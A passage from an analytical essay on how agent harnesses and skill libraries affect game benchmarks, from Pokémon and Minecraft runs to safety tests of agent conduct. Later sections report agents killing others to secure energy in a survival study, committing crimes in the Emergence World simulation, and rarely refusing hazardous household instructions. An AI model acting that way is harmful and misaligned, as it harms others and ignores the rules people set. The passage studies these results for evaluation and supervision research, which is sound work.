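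The last row of the table shows that CrossAgent did no better than the agents with one kind of action when it was trained without the single-step phase, so access to several levels was not enough to improve performance. Similarly, in CodeHack, adding primitive actions to skills lowered progress for models that answered without reasoning first. The CrossAgent researchers did not test a simple handwritten rule, such as using motion commands until the target is visible and screen positions afterwards. Such a test would show how much of the gain requires a learned choice.

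The CrossAgent paper compares its agent with the version of Game-TARS trained only on games, which averaged about 42%. The full Game-TARS averaged about 64% with raw inputs alone, well above either figure for CrossAgent. It was far ahead on embodied tasks and in combat, but CrossAgent did better on menus, with 78.8% against 55.4%.

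## Pokémon: one game series played with much help and with little

CrossAgent, OpenHA and Game-TARS all attempted the same set of Minecraft tasks, so their scores can at least be compared. The language models that played Pokémon in 2025 had no common test. Each played in a different harness, and the developers kept changing the harnesses.

Most of these models played Pokémon Red or Blue, two nearly identical games from the 1990s. The player has to win eight badges by defeating eight gym leaders, then beat a final series of opponents. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists the best-known attempts. Anthropic's Claude spent 35,000 actions on a small part of the game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue in 406 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the projects counted "steps" and "actions"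 differently and gave their models different kinds of help.

### Two ways to cross a map

David Hershey of Anthropic built Claude Plays Pokémon, a public stream in which Claude plays Pokémon Red. In 2025, the harness gave Claude a screenshot and some privileged game state, including the character's location and which squares it could walk on. Claude could also use a navigation tool to name a square on the screen, and the harness would walk the character there.

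Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built Gemini Plays Pokémon. His page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) describes a map that filled in as the character explored. Gemini received this map as text. For a difficult route, it could call a "pathfinder", a second instance of Gemini that worked through a search method, such as breadth-first search, in its reasoning. Breadth-first search checks every square one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

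The difference matters most in caves and mazes. The screen in Red shows only ten squares by nine, so if the exit was 30 squares away around several bends, Claude had to pick a series of intermediate squares and could choose a dead end each time. Gemini's pathfinder could plan the whole route in one call if the character had already explored the area. But a language model had to work out the path for Gemini, while ordinary code found it for Claude, so it is hard to say which of the two had more help with navigation.

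Gemini also had a helper for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave of the game. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) points out that this helper is for only one kind of puzzle. A third instance of Gemini reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next, using what the model remembered about the game.

Roughly every 100 actions, Zhang's harness also replaced the record of play with a summary, to limit how much Gemini had to read. It did this because Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the record grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

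### Why nobody could name a winner

Zhang asked viewers not to treat his project as a benchmark, because Claude and Gemini had different tools and information. He had also changed the harness during Gemini's first run. He says he gave no walkthroughs, but he once told Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He planned to make no such interventions in the second run.

An anonymous developer tried a more even comparison. In *Research Notes* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 played Red in almost the same harness, which the developer built from Hershey's basic code. The developer was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude in this setup. Gemini had somewhat better vision, while Claude was quicker to drop a mistaken belief. The evidence is informal, since the developer kept adjusting the harness and didn't report success rates.

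The notes are more useful for showing what each kind of help made up for:

- Coloured squares on the screenshot marked where the character could walk. Without them, the models spent much of their time trying to walk through walls. Even with them, a model sometimes took open ground for a building and searched it for a door.
- A text label gave the character's location. Without it, the models made up a location and acted on it. They sometimes argued that the label was wrong, until the prompt told them to trust it absolutely.
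- The navigation tool hid how poor the models were at planning any route more complicated than a straight line.
- A second model looked for signs that the player was stuck. This usually helped, but sometimes it repeated the player's mistake back to it. In one run, o3 spent about 800 actions convinced that another building was a Pokémon Center, where the player's creatures can heal.

Written advice helped a little too. When prompted to explore a forest maze by "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before trying the next, Claude did so and nearly reached the exit.

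Help of this kind was common, and descriptions of a harness did not always mention it. Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, examined nine open-source harnesses and found that just one gave the model only screenshots. Some described as screen-only also read coordinates from the console's memory. In one, the screenshot never reached the model. Hu quotes Julian Bradshaw, who had compared the Claude and Gemini harnesses and argued that Pokémon would be a good test only if models could manage mostly without specialized tools.

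### Tools that Gemini wrote for itself

In late 2025, Zhang used his own harness to race Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro on a live stream. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes the race, which took place in Crystal, a later game with 16 badges. By then, the harness let the model run code, place markers on the map and create its own tools. One of Gemini's tools, `press_sequence`, put a series of button presses into a single call.

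Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and defeated Red, the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. The models raced only once, but the gap is large, and the harness can't explain it if both models started with the same one.

Self-written tools complicate the comparison because the two models no longer have the same tools after a few hours of play, but this difference is part of what the race measures. A tool that Gemini writes during the game is its own work, like the skills Voyager wrote in Minecraft, whereas a pathfinder that Zhang designs is outside help. The harness still provided the ability to create tools, so a model that is good at programming benefits more from Zhang's design than it would from one that only accepts button presses.

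### Five parts of a harness

Karten and colleagues set up the PokéAgent Challenge to make such comparisons more systematic. They describe an agent by its model and five other properties: how it represents the game state, its tools, its memory, the feedback it receives, and any fine-tuning. The table describes the two streams, as they were around mid-2025, and the organisers' own agent in these terms.

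| | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon | PokéAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Screenshot, location, walkable squares, team | Screenshot, positions of objects, properties of squares | Screenshot, map, team, bag |
| Tools | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Pathfinder agent, code, self-written tools | Pathfinding, button presses, memory, review of progress |
| Memory | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Notepad, map markers, mental map | Knowledge base, history of actions |
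| Feedback | The model sees the result of each action | Varied | Other agents review the play |
| Fine-tuning | None | None | None |

The scheme helps show why comparing two streams is unfair, but applying its categories still takes judgment. Karten and colleagues say that the streams had no explicit way for an agent to evaluate its own decisions. Yet Zhang's page described the reviewing instance of Gemini in June 2025, and *Research Notes* mentions that Claude's stream had used one too. The difference in feedback was probably smaller than the table suggests.

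### One route, measured in real time

The challenge uses Pokémon Emerald, a 2004 game, and ends when the player defeats the first gym leader. This is only a small part of the game, but it takes thousands of decisions in some harnesses. Fifteen milestones mark the player's progress. The streams paused the game while the model reasoned, but the challenge lets it keep running, so slow reasoning uses up time.

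Karten and colleagues ran five models in their own harness. A central agent plans the route and calls other agents for battles, puzzles and getting unstuck. One agent only checks whether a goal has been reached, because the central agent sometimes moves on too early. The harness also has a tool that moves the player's character to a given position.

The table combines some of these results with human times and with entries from the competition, which Karten and colleagues ran in 2025.

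| Player | Time to defeat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz: scripts turned into trained networks | 40 minutes |
| Hamburg PokéRunners: reinforcement learning | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys: language model with a pathfinder | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest: Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools | 2 hours 4 minutes |
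| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

With the same harness, results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone, but its slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, so little can be concluded from a single stream. The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions, and Deepest used 649 actions while the winner used 1,608.

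The harness mattered at least as much. Karten and colleagues report that models without a harness made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also did badly, although they had tools for reading the game state, pressing buttons and finding paths. They often misjudged how far they had got in the game, so tools for acting were evidently not enough without a reliable record of progress.

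More information didn't always help either. When the organisers gave their agent access to a wiki, it sometimes found contradictory advice or applied tips for a different version of the game. They left the wiki out of their tests.

Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished the route. They differed in how much information they gave the agent. Anthonys read the walkable squares from the game's memory and used A* to find routes. Deepest gave its agent little privileged state, and its pathfinder could use only squares the agent had already seen. But Deepest also supplied a lot of advance knowledge, including pictures of buildings the agent had to find and a guidebook for each milestone, with advice such as the best starting creature for the first gym.

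### From scripts to trained networks

The winning entry, Heatz, used a language model to prepare the run and small neural networks to play it. Its developer, Junik Bae, calls the method Scripted Policy Distillation. It has three stages:

1. **Subgoals.** A language model divides the route into subgoals. For each one, it writes a function that reads the game state and returns true when the agent has reached the subgoal.
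2. **Scripts.** The model writes a program that tries to reach each subgoal. If the program fails or runs out of time, the model reads a log of the attempt and revises the program or the subgoal. The programs can ask a small vision model about details that the game state does not include.
3. **Training.** Once every script works, a neural network learns to imitate its successful runs. It then continues with reinforcement learning. At first, the script chooses 10% of the actions during practice, and this share gradually falls to zero.

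The first two stages resemble Voyager's loop, except that code, rather than a model, checks for success. The network learns from runs that already reach the goal, so it doesn't have to find a distant goal by chance.

The networks also improved on their teachers by finding shorter routes, avoiding unnecessary battles and moving through menus faster. Bae does not give a time for the scripts alone, so it is unclear how much of the 40 minutes is due to the training. The speed also comes with a loss of generality, because the network works only for the part of Emerald it was trained on.

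*ASH* (2026) describes an agent that, when stuck in Emerald, finds relevant internet videos on its own and learns from them. It kept progressing over several hours of play, while general-purpose models stopped near the start. It needs no human-labeled data or hand-designed rewards, but it depends on recordings of other people playing similar games.

### FireRed from screenshots

Claude's stream continued with newer models, and Claude Opus 4.7 finally finished Red in May 2026. Hu reports that its harness had gained tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, but had lost some of the visual hints and the second model that gave criticism.

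A month later, Anthropic announced on the launch page for Claude Fable 5 that the model had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from raw screenshots. It had no maps, navigation aids or additional information about the game state. According to the page, earlier Claude models had needed a complex harness.

This result can be consistent with the finding that models make no progress without a harness, because "vision-only" describes what the model could see and does not rule out a harness. A complete game produces far more text and images than a model can read at once, so the harness almost certainly preserved earlier progress in some way. Fable 5 is also newer than any of the models in the PokéAgent tests, and it played a different game. Together, the two results suggest that the necessary harness has become much smaller.

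Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of attempts, the number of decisions or the cost. Hu therefore built a similar harness in about 800 lines of Python and used it in July 2026 to run Fable 5 on a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. At each decision, the model received one screenshot and its own notes. It had two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for rewriting the notes. Every 20 decisions, the harness replaced the history with the model's own summary.

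Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. It usually pressed several buttons per decision, averaging 3.3. When the run reached its limit of 2,000 decisions, the character was on the way to the next major cave.

The run supports Anthropic's account of the early game, though it is a single attempt that covers one badge out of eight. It is weaker evidence of what a complete game would cost, because Hu's two articles measure the same 2,000 decisions in different ways. On the in-game clock, the decisions took 19 minutes out of about 25 hours, which implies nearly 160,000 decisions and about $5,800 for a full game. Measured by progress through the story, they covered about a tenth of the game, which implies 20,000 decisions and about $735.

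### The model knew the story

Hu read the model's notes and the summaries of its reasoning and found that the model had information from outside the screenshots. At decision 78, just after choosing its first creature, Fable 5 wrote down a plan to beat its rival, walk north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop and bring it back to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel until decision 219.

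The item's name is the best evidence, because the model could not have guessed it from the screen. The model also used English names such as "Viridian" and "Brock" throughout its notes, although the game was in Chinese. Later, it recognised an ordinary opponent from his opening line about shorts and tried to recall which creatures he had.

Hu had told the model in the prompt not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but this instruction could not remove the knowledge. With the parcel, the model checked its expectations against the screen, so it arguably followed the rule in part. Still, a player who plans from memory knows where to go next, which is one of the hardest things to work out in an unfamiliar role-playing game.

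The notes show that Fable 5 remembered the story, but not how much this helped. The model could know that the parcel is in Viridian City without knowing which squares are walls. On the way there, it ran into a ledge, looked for a gap and noted that characters can only jump down ledges. It learned this rule, or at least confirmed it, by playing.

For comparison, Hu ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Crystal. In 763 decisions, including restarts, the model tried three times to cross an early route and failed each time, even though it had understood the rule about ledges. Hu attributes this to the model's less detailed memory of Crystal. That may be right, but Crystal is also an older game with coarser graphics, and this route may be harder to cross.

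Gemini had the same problem as Claude, since its reviewing instance also gave advice from memory. Red, Blue and FireRed all take place in the same region, which players have described online for decades. Success in these games is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would do in a new one.

### A game without a guide

In August 2026, Hu's follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, gave Fable 5 a game it was unlikely to know. This was the Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game released in January 2026, in which the player joins the criminal organisation Team Rocket. The game runs on a modified version of FireRed, so its menus and battles were familiar, but its story was new. The harness and the limit of 2,000 decisions stayed the same.

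| After 2,000 decisions | FireRed | Team Rocket game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and part of the next route | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need for this | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written by the model | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screenshots | 8% | 11% |

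Fable 5 got about a third as far, wrote much more and reported being blocked more than three times as often. Few of its screenshots were repeats, which suggests it was not simply stuck in one place. It learned some of the game's rules, kept a list of dead ends and, after losing to another recruit, planned and won a rematch.

Hu treats the gap as a rough measure of how much the model loses without a walkthrough. But the maps also differ. The new game begins in a warehouse that is much more confusing than the small town at the start of FireRed, so a model that knew neither game would probably have got further in FireRed. The estimates of human playing time correct for this only roughly. Hu plans a better test, using a version of FireRed with the same graphics but a rearranged map, where the model's memory of the original would mislead it.

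### What stronger models still need

Fable 5's most revealing mistake in the Team Rocket game was failing to connect a quest with a building it had already seen. At decision 456, the character stood in front of a building with the usual red roof and emblem of a Pokémon Center. Fable 5 said that it looked like a Pokémon Center and walked on. More than 1,100 decisions later, it received a quest that involved the Pokémon Center on the same island. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the building might be.

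Fable 5 recognised the building, which the models of 2025 might not have done, but failed to store its location in a form it could use later. Reading the screen has therefore become less of an obstacle, but building a map from many screens remains difficult. The frequent reports of being blocked suggest that choosing a path on a single screen is not fully solved either.

Fable 5 tried to draw its own map in its notes, with abbreviations for entrances, lanes and stairs. Hu asks whether text can hold a map of a whole island. In Gemini Plays Pokémon, Gemini used a text map to cross large areas in 2025, which is some evidence that it can, but the harness had filled in that map with exact data from the game's memory. Producing an accurate map from screenshots may be harder than storing one as text. However, *Research Notes* reports that text maps hardly helped the models of the time, even when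 the data came from the game's memory.

Memory support also remains useful. Without its notes, Fable 5 would have had only a brief summary of events more than 20 decisions earlier. Anthropic reports that stronger models can gain more from such support. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to files for notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as it improved those of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

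A skill library for current models should therefore contain different skills from one for the models of 2025. Skills for moving to a visible square or clearing a dialogue box probably save time and money, but Fable 5 can do both with buttons. A skill that records explored squares and plans a route back to a known place would address the weakness in the Team Rocket run. Hu deliberately left such tools out, so it is still unknown how much a map would narrow the gap between the two games.

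## What a test score measures when the agent acts through skills

A map tool would probably help Fable 5 in the Team Rocket game, but the score would then measure the model and the tool together. Every interface has this effect to some degree, because it does some of the model's work and makes some results achievable. Three Minecraft benchmarks divide the work between model and interface in quite different ways.

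### Three Minecraft benchmarks

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 video games. In the Minecraft task, the agent starts with nothing and has to obtain one of eight items, ranging from a crafting table to a diamond pickaxe and a nether portal. The model receives a text description of its surroundings and writes JavaScript using functions supplied by Voyager, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`. The agent has 100 steps, and the harness checks whether the item is in its inventory.

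Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini each scored 75% by making six of the eight items every time. Three people new to the game averaged 70.8%. The models missed the enchanting table and the nether portal, and the portal may have been impossible. A nether portal is a structure that the player builds and lights, so it can't be in an inventory, and the inventory check that Park and colleagues describe could never succeed for it.

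All eight Llama, Qwen and Minitron models scored zero, and five of the six smallest never wrote code that ran. Their scores are weak evidence of whether they could plan, since an 8-billion-parameter model in Odyssey obtained a diamond in every run when it only had to name ready-made skills.

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tests construction with 723 tasks, such as building an arch bridge or a wheelchair-accessible house. Code checks the material, shape and size of the result, whether every block connects to the ground, and how much stress the structure is under. It also checks whether the agent built the parts in a sensible order. The agent is a modified version of MINDcraft. It doesn't have to walk around the site, because the harness places each block instantly with the game's `setblock` command.

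GPT-5 mini met all the pass-or-fail requirements in 39.6% of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro in 38.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.6%. Two construction engineers scored about 90% on a sample of 25 tasks.

*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 requests from eight experienced players, such as fetching a pickaxe from a named chest or building a pyramid of sand. An agent running on GPT-4o split these into 216 subtasks. It could ask the player for missing details, then wrote code that called skills for walking, mining and crafting. The rules prohibited administrator commands, such as teleporting, and any search beyond the loaded part of the world. After each subtask, a model compared the character's position, inventory and surroundings with what they had been before it.

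The agent failed 71 of the 216 subtasks. Mohan Doss and colleagues give causes for 52 of these failures, including 24 errors in the code. In one, the agent said it needed "NaN" cobblestone, which is code for "not a number". Players often rescued a failed task by simplifying the request or supplying coordinates, so the results also depend on their help. The researchers tested only one model.

| Benchmark | What the interface does | What the model still has to do |
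|---|---|---|
| Orak | Finds blocks, walks, digs and looks up recipes | Write code; work out the order and quantities |
| MineCEraft | Puts any block anywhere at once | Design a structure and give its coordinates without seeing it |
| MineNPC-Task | Walks, mines and crafts; passes questions to the player | Interpret requests, write code and remember places |

### Text in place of sight

The first distortion comes from privileged state, which can replace perception altogether. Park and colleagues measured this in games where the text contained only information that a screenshot also showed. The effect was largest in Stardew Valley, a farming game where the agent has 13 days to earn as much as possible. A score of 100 equals an expert player's profit.

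| Model | Text | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2 | 7.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6 | 0.0 | 49.8 |

Human novices averaged 69.8, so GPT-4o farmed better than a beginner only when a program described the field to it. In the fighting game Street Fighter III, however, Claude and Gemini did slightly better with screenshots than with text. Fable 5's progress in FireRed suggests that newer models would probably lose less when given screenshots instead of text.

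Rules against cheating don't completely remove this problem. MineNPC-Task uses the loaded area as a substitute for line of sight, but that area can include ore inside solid rock and chests behind walls.

In MineCEraft, the model receives no picture of what it has built, while the engineers used the ordinary game and could see their work. This disadvantage may explain part of the gap between 40% and 90%, but the experiment can't show how much.

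### When the skill makes the decision

The second distortion occurs when a skill contains the strategy that the test is supposed to measure. Darkest Dungeon, another game in Orak, involves exploring dungeons and fighting monsters, but fixed rules do all the exploring and the model makes decisions only in combat. GPT-4o's score of 93.4, slightly above the novices' 90.3, therefore measures only its combat decisions.

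A skill can automate many actions without causing this problem. In Stardew Valley, `water_seeds` waters every plant and `buy_item` works from anywhere, so the model doesn't have to steer the character around the field, but it still has to decide what to grow. It starts with 200 gold. Parsnip seeds cost 20, take four days to grow and sell for 35. Ten plants bring in 350 gold, enough for 17 more seeds, and the next harvest pays for 30. The third harvest, on the last day, would leave 1,055 gold, close to the expert's 1,156. But watering 30 plants takes 60 units of energy and the character has only 50 a day, so the model has to plan around that limit too.

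An interface can also remove the reason for a good strategy. Lee and colleagues measure how efficiently an agent builds by adding up the distances between consecutive blocks. For $n$ blocks and a total distance $L$, counted in steps along the grid, the score is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{n-1}{L}\right).$$

If a program lays a floor of 10 by 10 blocks and starts every row from the same side, the ten rows take 9 steps each, and the nine moves to the start of the next row take 10 each. The total is 180 steps, so the score is 99/180, or 55%. Reversing direction in every second row would reduce the total to 99 steps and raise the score to 100%.

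The three stronger models in the main comparison averaged between 56% and 60%, close to the result of this simple loop, while the engineers averaged 96%. A person who has to walk back across the floor soon notices the wasted effort, but a `setblock` command takes the same effort wherever the block goes. When Lee and colleagues told the models to think about placement order, efficiency on a foundation task rose from 58% to 79% for two of them and to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. These models could evidently plan an efficient path but had little reason to.

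The `setblock` command also allows mistakes that are hard to make in ordinary play. A player normally has to place a block against an existing one, but `setblock` can leave a block floating in the air. Some of the models' failures on ground connection might not have occurred with ordinary controls.

### A limit of 150 decisions

The third distortion comes from how a test counts steps. Suppose a task takes 2,000 primitive actions and the test ends after 150 decisions. Three agents always choose the right actions, but their skills differ in length.

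| Average actions per decision | Actions possible in 150 decisions | Decisions needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 2,000 | Stops after 7.5% of the task |
| 10 | 1,500 | 200 | Stops after 75% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 100 | Finishes with 50 decisions to spare |

The agent must average at least 2,000/150, or about 13.3, actions per decision. An agent that averages 10 fails even if it makes no mistakes, while one that averages 20 passes even if a third of its decisions achieve nothing. On a pass-or-fail test, the three agents would score 0%, 0% and 100%, even though all of them could be running the same model.

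The limit also discourages careful use of a mixed interface. If every skill lasts 20 actions, the agent can use single actions for at most 52 of its 150 decisions, because 98 skills and 52 single actions make 2,012 actions. With 97 skills and 53 single actions, it reaches only 1,993 and fails.

Orak limits Stardew Valley to 150 steps, with up to two actions per step. With the supplied skills, 300 actions are plenty. If the model had to handle each plant separately, the parsnip plan would need more than 200 actions for watering in dry weather, even with only 25 plants in the last round. Planting and harvesting would take about 100 more, which would exceed the limit even without counting walking.

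A limit of 3,000 primitive actions would let all three agents in the table finish, but the first would make 20 times as many model calls as the third. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions and primitive actions the agent took.

### Actions missing from a test of conduct

These problems matter more when the test measures behaviour rather than skill at a game. An agent can't attack or steal if its interface offers no way to do so, and a record free of attacks and theft may then be due more to the list of actions than to the model.

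Masumori and Ikegami (2025) state their full action interface in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, use energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can collect energy from sources on the grid and send messages to nearby agents. The prompt describes the world and the available actions but gives the agents no goal.

| Action | Effect |
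|---|---|
| Move | Costs 2 units of energy |
| Stay | Costs 1 unit |
| Reproduce | Costs 150 units and creates a new agent |
| Share | Gives energy to an agent nearby |
| Attack | Kills another agent and takes its energy |

In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami disabled attacking and sharing to study reproduction. The population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew rapidly and few died. This experiment couldn't have shown aggression, because the agents had no way to attack. In the next experiment, the researchers restored both actions and capped the population at 60. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents then sometimes killed others, while GPT-4.1 mini agents did not.

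A harsher test put two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy and no source of more. A repeat of the test used a prompt that presented the situation as a game. The table shows the proportion of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attack | Share | Attack, "game" prompt | Share, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
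| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had only six trials. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five trials out of six, and Claude Sonnet 4's change from 17% to zero would come from a single trial.

The differences between models are still large enough to suggest that they respond differently to this situation. The attacks are harder to interpret. The interface combines theft and killing in one action, so an agent can't show that it would take some of its neighbour's energy but wouldn't kill for it. Listing "attack" among five actions may also cue models to choose it, much as the names of CodeHack's skills cued models to useful tricks.

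How an interface presents information can also affect behavior. In earlier tests with single agents, every model collected two to three times as much energy when it received coordinates as when it received a map drawn in text characters. An agent that misreads its surroundings will run short of energy more often, and that alone may make it more aggressive. Masumori and Ikegami avoided this by using coordinates in all later experiments.

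Descriptions of actions need the same care. The command list that Lee and colleagues reproduce from MINDcraft includes `!attackPlayer`, with a reminder that this is just a game and causes no real harm. Their prompt also tells the agent not to refuse requests. These instructions hardly matter for building a bridge, but they would matter a great deal in a test of aggression. The reminder's effect is also hard to predict. GPT-4o attacked far less often when the prompt called the situation a game, though one might expect the opposite.

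### Harm inside a skill

Even when the interface allows harm, the model may not have chosen it. Suppose an agent needs wood and calls `mineBlock` for an oak log. The function looks for logs nearby and may pick one from the wall of another player's house. The model specified only the type of block and may never have read the code that picked this one. Whether the model acted carelessly depends on what the skill's description included and whether the model had information about the house.

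Good conduct can also come from code. MINDcraft's `!digDown` command stops before lava, water or a long fall, so an agent that uses it looks careful whether or not the model considered the danger. MINDcraft also has "modes", behaviours such as self-defence and hunting that run without a decision from the model. Lee and colleagues switched these modes off. In a test of conduct, an agent with hunting switched on might kill an animal even though its model never chose to.

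Household safety tests can also miss dangers that begin and end within a single skill. *IS-Bench* (2025) gives agents 18 skills for 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks. According to *EMBGuard* (2026), the test checks some safety conditions immediately before each action and others only at the end. If a skill turned on a burner beside a towel and turned it off again before finishing, neither check would catch the danger.

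Weak skills can also hide an agent's willingness to follow dangerous instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises SafeAgentBench, which includes 450 hazardous household tasks. Agents refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions, but no agent carried out more than 69% of the detailed ones. In many of the remaining cases, the agents probably tried and failed. Better skills could turn these failures into harm even if the model became no more willing to comply. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) evaluates perception, planning and action separately, which helps distinguish a refusal from a dangerous plan that failed.

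### Testing the system instead of the model

Deployed agents will have tools, so testing them without tools may measure the wrong thing. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests for long-running agents should examine the whole system, including the other agents and the environment. Its simulated town offers more than 120 tools. Agents can write new ones, which become available to everyone if 70% of voters approve. The software enforces the conditions for using each tool, so an agent can't vote unless it is at the town hall.

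Emergence AI's *Emergence World* ran five towns of ten agents for up to 15 days. Four towns used a single model each, and one used a mixture. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the available tools included punching, intimidation and arson. Because agents could break the rules, the results are more informative than those from a town without such tools.

| Model | Crimes | What happened to the town |
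|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | All agents died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Ended after about 4 days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |

Claude agents committed no crimes when all the other agents were also Claude, but they committed some in the mixed town. This is good evidence for testing the whole system, because the model and the catalogue of tools stayed the same and only the other agents changed.

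The table is a weak basis for ranking models, although Angelo (2026) uses it that way in the headline *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The figures come from one representative run of each town, and Emergence AI says they are not causal claims about the models. The totals also depend on how long each town lasted. Gemini's town had almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but both averaged about 46 a day. GPT-5 mini's agents committed few crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive.

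The agents didn't always have the same options either. About 40 of the tools, including `punch` and `intimidate`, appear only when an agent's recent reasoning suggests they are relevant. An agent already thinking about a fight is therefore more likely to have `punch` as an option.

A company deciding whether to release a particular agent needs to test the complete system, and to test it again when the tools change. The results don't justify a general claim about the model. Removing the skills doesn't isolate the model either, because key presses are also an interface and may be a poor match for how the agent will work.

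### What to disclose and compare

Lee and colleagues set a good example by printing their prompt and command list, although they mention `setblock` only in an appendix. For readers to judge what a score means, a report should disclose:

- every action and its description, the code behind each skill, who wrote it, and any behaviour that runs automatically;
- what the agent observes, and whether this comes from the screen or from the simulator's internal state;
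- the prompt, memory and any help from people;
- limits and results in decisions, primitive actions and game time, and whether the game pauses for the model;
- how the test judges success.

A test of conduct also needs a record of the actions available at each decision and of what each skill did while it ran. Without that record, evaluators can't tell which behavior the model chose and which came from the skill's code.

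Running several models through the same interface isolates the difference between them, but only for that interface. Mohan Doss and colleagues recommend such comparisons as a next step for their benchmark. Small details of the harness can still change the scores. When Lee and colleagues removed the instruction to be very brief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for building parts in the right order rose from 60% to 100% on the small task sample, but its score for connecting every block to the ground fell from 83% to 67%.

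Running one model through several harnesses measures how much the harness contributes to the score. In Orak, GPT-4o used the same Minecraft functions throughout and scored 0% when it only wrote code, 50% when it also reviewed its failures, and 71% when it could retrieve knowledge and reuse stored skills. Park and colleagues credit the last gain mainly to the stored skills, but they added knowledge retrieval at the same time.

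A stronger design tests at least two models with the same two interfaces, as CodeHack did with 14 models and three interfaces. It also reports results for equal numbers of primitive actions as well as equal numbers of decisions. If one model leads with both interfaces, the lead probably comes from the model, but if the order reverses, each score describes only that pairing of model and interface. A script that picks skills at random would show how much of the score needs no language model, and people using the same text and commands would provide a fairer human baseline.

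An equivalent test of conduct would repeat the same situation and change only the harmful action. Researchers could remove the action, give it a neutral name or add a milder alternative. In the starvation test, a milder action could let an agent take some of its neighbour's energy without killing the neighbour.

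## LogicGuard: supervising an agent at the level of its skills

Making diamond tools in Minecraft takes about 24,000 key and mouse actions, far too many for a supervisor to approve one by one. An agent that acts through skills can mine its first diamond in about 36 calls, so it is practical to check every call. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a program does the checking. One language model, the actor, chooses the next skill. Another, the critic, analyzes finished episodes and writes rules that block unsafe or wasteful choices.

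### The actor, the critic and the rules

The actor, GPT-4.1, receives a text description of the game and proposes a call such as `mineBlock` or `craftItem`. These functions resemble Voyager's, but each call mines or crafts a single item. Before the call runs, a verifier written in ordinary code checks it against the rules. If a rule forbids the call, the actor receives the rule with an explanation and has to choose again.

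The rules use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true always, eventually, next or until something else happens. They have the form

$$G(\phi_s \Rightarrow X(\phi_a)).$$

$G$ means "always" and $X$ means "next". The condition $\phi_s$ describes the state, and $\phi_a$ requires or forbids an action. In Minecraft, the verifier reduces the state to 30 true-or-false statements, such as "the agent has at least three cobblestones". The rules can refer only to these statements and to 20 actions.

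The critic, OpenAI's o3-mini, writes rules in response to errors the game reports and steps that seem wasteful. It also revises rules that together leave the actor with no permitted action.

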